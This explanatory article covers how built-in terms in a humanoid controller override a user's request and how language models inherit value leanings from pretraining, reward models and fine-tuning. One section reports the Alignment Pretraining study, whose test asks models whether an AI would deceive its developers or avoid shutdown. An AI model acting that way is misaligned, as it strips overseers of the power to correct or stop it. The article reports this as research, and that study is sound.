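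Removing the safety term hardly changed the results in simulation and sometimes improved them. On the physical robot, removing it caused severe instability, because the robot placed its feet less precisely and used large commands that the simulator models poorly. A developer who tested only in simulation might conclude that the safety term is useless.

### When fixed weights override a request

Suppose Tomas wants a humanoid to slide its feet along the floor because its footsteps wake him. With *BFM-Zero*'s discount factor of 0.98, a reward repeated at every step adds up to 50 times its size. The example below uses the real weights with invented totals.

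| Gait | Tomas's term | Style total | Safety total | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping | 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 + 1 − 0.2 = 10.8 |
| Sliding | 11 | −20 | −60 | 11 − 1 − 1.2 = 8.8 |

The robot steps even though Tomas's own objective favours sliding. The style term favours stepping by 2 and the safety term by 1, so the robot will slide only if Tomas's term favours sliding by more than 3. A moderate difference between the recordings and the robot's practice is enough to produce the style totals. A gait earns about 20 if its states are 1.5 times as common in the recordings as in practice, and about −20 if they are 1.5 times as common in practice as in the recordings.

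Multiplying all his scores by ten would not help Tomas, because the software rescales every task vector to a length of 16. Wang and colleagues also multiply the extra terms by the average size of the user's term during training, so larger training rewards would not change the balance between them either. Because that average covers many objectives, the extra terms more easily override the preferences of a user whose options differ only slightly in value.

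Fixed weights don't guarantee safety either. If sliding were worth 14 to Tomas, the robot would slide despite the penalties. A hard limit, such as a motor controller that rejects any command beyond a joint's range, would hold for every task vector.

### A missing skill or an opposing term

Tomas would see the same stepping gait if the robot had never learned to slide its feet, but the remedy would be different. More data and practice can teach a missing skill, but they will not remove a term in the objective that opposes it, and better training may even make the robot follow that term more closely.

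A developer can compare F · z, Q_D and Q_R for many actions in a given state to tell whether the controller is overriding the user or lacks a skill. If some action has a clearly higher F · z than the one the policy chose, but lower style or safety values, the extra terms are probably overriding the user. If every action has a low F · z, a missing skill is more likely. The estimates can be wrong for unfamiliar actions, so the developer should also run the alternatives in simulation.

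Sometimes the skill is there but the user has no way to ask for it. *BFM-Zero* had no training with objects, yet Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Jacobian Steer*, got it to lift a shutter, pass underneath on its feet and stand up on the other side, without changing the controller. Their method samples small changes to the robot's joint commands, written Δu, and converts each into a change in the task vector:

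Δz = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹ Δu.

J lists how strongly each of the 29 joint commands responds to each of the 256 numbers in the task vector, and λ prevents very large changes. The method simulates the candidates, improves the sampling over several rounds, carries out the best one briefly, then repeats the process. The robot also climbed over a hurdle and used a cube in its hands to press down a door handle.

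Searching over task vectors directly did not lift the shutter in any of ten runs. Adding changes directly to the joint commands got the robot through, but it crawled on its torso. The controller therefore already had much of the coordination needed for the task. The search requires a simulator with full information about contacts and a written list of stages, so it is more useful to a developer diagnosing a failure than to someone like Tomas.

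### Defaults that users cannot see

There is a good case for the extra terms, since few users specify everything they care about. A reward for raising the arms doesn't specify what the rest of the body should do, and *BFM-Zero* produced visibly different behaviours for one such reward, depending on which sample of states the software scored. Something has to determine these details, and human movement is a reasonable default. The people who judged Meta Motivo's movement more natural than the specialists' would probably agree. Safety terms also protect the hardware, which may not belong to the user.

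The objection is that users cannot see or change these terms. When the robot lifts its feet, Tomas may think that he entered his objective badly or that the robot cannot slide, because he has no reason to suspect that a style weight of 0.05 is the cause.

Some of this is easy to fix. Wang and colleagues give their policy separate inputs for heading and speed, along with markers that show whether each instruction applies. A developer could similarly vary the style weight during training, give it to the policy as an input, and let users choose their own value. The safety weight could stay fixed, as long as the documentation explains what it discourages. However, people will sometimes disagree about where style ends and safety begins. For example, a penalty on foot angle affects style but may also affect safety, since poor foot placement was one reason the physical robot became unstable.

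### Checks for leakage

A developer can check for built-in values by reversing the user's objective. In a forward-backward model, reversing the sign of every score turns z into −z. Suppose the robot's footsteps measure 45 decibels when Tomas rewards quiet and 55 when the software reverses his scores, while specialists trained without the extra terms reach 35 and 65. Tomas then controls only a third of the possible range. If retraining the shared controller without the style term widens the range, that term was restricting his control. If the range stays the same, the developer should look for a missing skill or feature, or for policies that have all collapsed into similar behaviour. Developers should run this test in a simulator, because the reverse of a sensible request can be dangerous.

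Another useful test is to remove the objective and see what the robot does when the user wants nothing in particular. A task vector of zero is unlike anything in training, where every vector has a length of 16. Giving every state the same score doesn't avoid the problem, because the software would rescale the resulting vector to full length, turning any error in how the features represent a constant into a full-strength objective. A cleaner test is to train a second policy with F · z left out. If Tomas's robot moves almost exactly as it would under this second policy, his request is having little effect.

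The most demanding check is to retrain on different behaviour data while keeping the objectives, the features that B can receive and the extra terms the same. Any consistent differences in the results then come from the data. The developer needs several training runs on each collection because results can differ between runs on the same data. *BFM-Zero* compared collections using only one run for each, so chance may account for part of the difference. The test objectives should include some that neither collection covers well, because two collections of people walking will probably produce similar robots, and comparing those robots would not reveal a preference that both collections contain.

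## Values that language models carry over from pretraining

A developer can delete the rewards from a robot's log and keep the record of what followed each action, but text has no separate record of rewards to delete. A language model begins as a *base model*, a network that learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text that people wrote for their own purposes. A hotel review may mention that the rooms are ten minutes from the station and "mercifully quiet". To predict such sentences well, the network has to learn both where hotels tend to be and that guests like quiet. Advice, news reports and obituaries also mix facts with preferences, so the base model learns both.

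Of the systems described so far, a base model is most like a policy that copies recorded drivers, except that its actions are words. It gives a high probability to answers that people would often write, whether because the answers are true or because people approve of them.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares open training collections with the models trained on them. It reports a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in the data and those in the models' answers across eight policy issues. Most base models already showed the same skew before anyone trained them to be assistants. A correlation over eight issues is weak evidence of cause, so experiments that change the training data provide stronger evidence.

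### How a leaning survives a reward

After pretraining comes *post-training*. Developers first train the model on example conversations, which they call *supervised fine-tuning*, and then usually on people's comparisons of answers. If they use a reward model, they look for answers with high rewards but penalise the language model for moving away from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, start from the exact solution to this trade-off:

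π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the base model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same formula as in the example where Karl stayed on the café road, with β in place of 1/T.

Suppose Noor and Tomas both ask how to deal with a difficult neighbour. Answer A recommends talking it over and answer B recommends standing firm. The base model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Noor prefers A, and Tomas prefers B just as strongly, with β times the difference in reward equal to 1 for each.

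| User | Weight on A | Weight on B | Chance of the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 0.8 × e = 2.17 | 0.2 | 92% |
| Tomas | 0.8 | 0.2 × e = 0.54 | 40% |

Tomas usually gets the answer he likes less, although the reward describes his preference perfectly. He would need a reward difference of 1.39 to get B half the time, and 3.77 to get it as often as Noor gets A. Tripling β would raise the chance of getting the preferred answer to 99% for Noor and 83% for Tomas, but it would also amplify the effect of any errors in the reward.

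Best-of-n partly solves the problem. If the reward ranks the answers correctly, Tomas gets B whenever at least one attempt produces it, which happens 89% of the time with ten attempts.

In the formula, the reward shifts the log odds of the preferred answer by exactly 1 for both users, and only their starting points differ. In real models, the shift may be larger in one direction than the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measured how far cues in a prompt shifted models' moral choices. Models that already favoured one option were generally easier to push further towards it than away from it, though there were exceptions even among strong preferences. In dilemmas about whom to treat first, 44% of the cases with no initial preference were still significantly easier to push one way, which a developer would have missed by checking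 only the default answers.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) found a similar pattern for broader values. Models hardly changed when told to reject benevolence or concern for everyone's welfare, and many could be steered towards hedonism but not away from it. Both papers steered models with prompts rather than rewards, so they don't test the formula directly, but they suggest that someone with unusual preferences may face more resistance than the 92% and 40% figures imply.

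### Reward models have leanings of their own

The example assumed a perfect reward. In practice, developers usually build a reward model by training a language model further on comparisons, so the reward model may start with the same leanings as the model it is meant to correct.

Christian and colleagues tested ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing ever in one word and half asking for the worst. Each reward model scored 263 possible answers from a dictionary that psychologists compiled. The dictionary sorts words into *agency*, which concerns individual goals (success, freedom, ability), and *communion*, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship).

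When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were prompted for the worst thing, so the models were not just scoring certain words highly regardless of the prompt. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

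A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less clear results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so they may reflect preferences for certain words more than values.

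These ten models also differed in size and came from several developers. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the leaning at earlier stages of training. They found the same split in the word probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both the original pretrained versions and those trained to follow instructions.

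They also ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives

log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x) = β r(x, y) + a constant,

so we can treat the difference between any two language models as the reward that would turn one into the other. Words that neither model would ever produce can have huge differences, so the researchers multiplied each difference by the word's average probability under the two models. For turning Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so we can't assume that larger models have outgrown it.

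### How many comparisons it takes

The most direct test trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical comparisons and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed early and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but using more of them reduced the gap. Runs with 13,000 to 77,000 comparisons left a clear gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two models close together.

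In two cases, training did not remove the differences between reward models. One built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the others after about 100,000 comparisons. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That team's method is designed to preserve the network's ability to generate text and may also preserve its leanings, so ordinary training with as many comparisons might still remove the difference.

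The training experiments used a single prompt about the greatest thing ever, and a model that scores "Freedom" highly may not favour independence in a page of advice. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers a few words long, but such answers are still very different from a conversation.

If the leaning carries over to full answers, it affects users through both the base model's probabilities and the reward. Suppose the reward model raises β times the reward of answer A by 0.5 for everyone. Noor's difference grows to 1.5 and Tomas's shrinks to 0.5, so they now get their preferred answers 95% and 29% of the time, respectively.

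### Personal weights on inherited features

Giving Tomas personal weights doesn't automatically solve this, because the shared network in a reward-feature model also starts from a base model. Barreto and colleagues used Gemma's pretrained parameters and replaced only the final layer before training.

Tomas's weights can correct a leaning if one of the features captures it. If a feature separates independence from closeness, his choices will give that feature a positive or negative weight, whichever matches his preference. But suppose the network represents many kinds of warmth and only one kind of independence. Tomas likes advice to rely on himself and dislikes advice to compete with others. If both kinds of advice get the same feature values, no weights can distinguish between them, just as no weights could express Vera's concern for the battery.

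Nobody can tell from the published tests how often this happens, because Christian and colleagues examined reward models that pool everyone's choices. The main simulated users in Barreto and colleagues' tests judged answers only by properties that are neither good nor bad in themselves.

There is some evidence that the base model matters for personalisation. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a written user profile improved some reward models but not others, depending on the base model. A larger base model isn't necessarily better, since the smaller of two Llama models matched or beat the larger one with most methods.

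*PAFO* (2026) reports that even personalised reward models predict the choices of users with rare preferences much less accurately, because few training comparisons come from people like them. This shortage of data is a separate problem from the base model's leanings. The paper proposes training a specialist model for each preference group, from the rarest to the most common, and then training one shared model on what the specialists learned. This stops the majority's comparisons from outweighing the minority's, but it doesn't remove leanings that every specialist inherits from the base model.

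### Changing what the base model reads

The comparison between Gemma and Llama shows that base models matter, but it does not show which part of their training is responsible. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it more likely to behave like them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the text about AI.

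Their test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The *misaligned* action would help an AI system pursue goals of its own, for example by deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, some describing good behaviour and others bad. These made up about 1% of the training text. All the models then went through the same post-training. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions. The last column is for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

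| Change to the pretraining text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Documents about good behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 43% |

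The good documents worked almost as well on the remaining questions, which had no matching documents. On these, the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%. Identical post-training did not erase the difference between 34% and 9%. The good documents also lowered average scores on general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Other results fit this account less well. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining ended up at 21%, better than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, but adding the same kind of document at the end had the opposite effect. Stories about virtuous AI characters worked much less well than documents about the tested situations, so the model may have learned how to answer this kind of question more than it acquired a general character. Consistent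 with this, most differences on a separate personality test disappeared after post-training.

OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had none of this training but chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time under the same instruction. The experiment shows that pretraining text can have a lasting effect, but other kinds of training can produce an equally low score. The experiment also relied on multiple-choice questions and a single training run for each condition.

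### Which stage sets the values?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) attribute models' values mostly to supervised fine-tuning. At many points during post-training, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

The models' stances shifted early in fine-tuning, and the direction depended on the training examples. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers it gave on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share had essentially peaked after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of tasks, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and left the neutral share almost unchanged. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat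 were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both collections mostly to teach models to follow instructions, so they can change a model's politics without meaning to.

Training on people's comparisons changed little afterwards. In two standard collections, the chosen and rejected answers usually differed in style or length and took much the same stance, so the comparisons contained little information about values. Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The effect depended on the algorithm:

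- Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the fine-tuned model barely changed the stances on immigration, though a weaker penalty allowed more movement.
- Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the chosen answers were supportive. When they were opposed, the model moved only part of the way.

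The second result looks like the case of Noor and Tomas again, in that a model more fully follows the preference it already leans towards than the opposite one.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Another model generated these comments, following a list of principles that the researchers call a constitution. They trained one version of their 3-billion-parameter model on the comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only in the final stage. Both versions then had the same post-training.

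The model trained on them throughout followed the constitution better. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, it also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late version. The advantage was only about 4 points for a smaller model trained on less text. The early version ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the late version and the ordinary model ranked learning and creativity highest. Changing the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% made little difference to these results. Late exposure was enough, however, for the model to resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

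These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because each group found that the stage it varied mattered. Bhatia and colleagues varied post-training and explicitly set pretraining aside, while Minder and colleagues varied pretraining. Minder and colleagues also found that the advantage in dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the comments from pretraining. Pretraining made certain values available, and fine-tuning determined whether the assistant expressed them. In one test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained on the comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing article at an average of 21% of its usual rate, while an ordinary model never cited it.

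A short update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports this for much larger models. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On most safety tests, the resulting models performed very similarly to the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The experiment does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, and the team warns against assuming that other model families behave the same way.

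Studies disagree about timing. Minder and colleagues found that late exposure did not change the model's values, but Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added in the last 1% of training. One likely reason is that Tice and colleagues' documents closely resembled the test questions, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were unlike anything in the comments.

The effects of documents added late in training can also wear off. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an existing Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the questions and answers, so the comparison favours the documents.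 After further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, the advantage was gone. The effects of Tice and colleagues' late documents lasted through training on over two million conversations, but those documents contained about a hundred times as many words as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's.

### What a developer can do about it

| Remedy | What happens to the leaning |
|---|---|
| More comparisons from many raters | The raters' shared preferences gradually replace it |
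| More comparisons from the user | The user's own preference replaces it, if the features can express that preference |
| Learning features with raters told apart | It stays, but the features keep more of what people disagree about |
| Filtering the training text | Part of it goes, if the filter catches the text responsible |
| Adding training text | One that the developer chose replaces it |
| Comparing base models | It stays, but the developer may be able to see it |

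More comparisons help only if the answers in each pair differ in the relevant value. A hundred thousand pairs that differ only in length will teach a reward model only about length. To correct a leaning towards closeness, a developer needs pairs in which one answer favours closeness and the other independence, and should have them rated by people who disagree about which is better. Labelling the raters keeps the features usable for personalisation, but it doesn't change the values the network started with.

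Filtering is the only remedy in the table that is meant to remove a leaning without replacing it with another, and its results are modest. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents but lowered the misaligned share after post-training only from 34% to 28%. The filtered model's answers on personality tests were also closer to chance, probably because its training data contained so little about how AI systems behave. Filtering is even less practical for everyday values, because removing every hotel review that expresses a liking for quiet would also remove much of the model's knowledge of hotels.

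In another update, Google DeepMind's team reports that removing fine-tuning examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly, even though fine-tuning data seems easier to filter than pretraining data because it has far fewer examples. The team investigated traits in Gemini including negative emotion and confusion about the date.

Adding text had the largest effect in these experiments, but it replaces one leaning with another. Someone has to write the constitution or decide which behaviour counts as good. Those choices are easy to defend when the documents discourage deception, but harder when users reasonably differ on the subject. If a developer added documents praising compromise and the base probability of answer A rose from 0.8 to 0.9, Tomas's chance of getting his preferred answer would fall from 40% to 23%. Like the style term in a humanoid controller, the added text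 would influence every user's results without appearing in anyone's stated objective. A developer could instead add examples of an assistant adapting to people with different tastes, but neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues measured whether this would serve those people more equally.

Correcting the base model's probabilities directly would still leave a choice to the developer. Adding 1.39 to β times the reward of answer B would offset the base model's higher probability for A, and Noor and Tomas would each get their preferred answer 73% of the time. But this treats an even split as neutral, which would be a bad choice if the base model gave A a higher probability because A was true. Cancelling all of the base model's probabilities would be worse still, because they also keep the answers grammatical and relevant.

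Comparing base models can show where a correction is needed. A developer could train the same reward-feature model from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, fit Tomas's weights in each from the same 30 choices, and look for pairs of answers on which the three disagree. Since Tomas's choices and the comparisons were the same each time, those disagreements come from the base models or from chance in training. Repeating each run with a different random seed would help to tell which. The developer could then ask Tomas which answer he prefers in each of those pairs, so that the ranking depends on his preference rather than on the choice of base model.

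Averaging the three predictions would be worse than asking him, since Gemma and Qwen both lean towards communion and would together outweigh Llama. Comparing the predictions also wouldn't reveal a leaning that all three models share. Even the Llama-based reward models, which leaned towards agency by comparison, had more communion words than agency words among their top ten.
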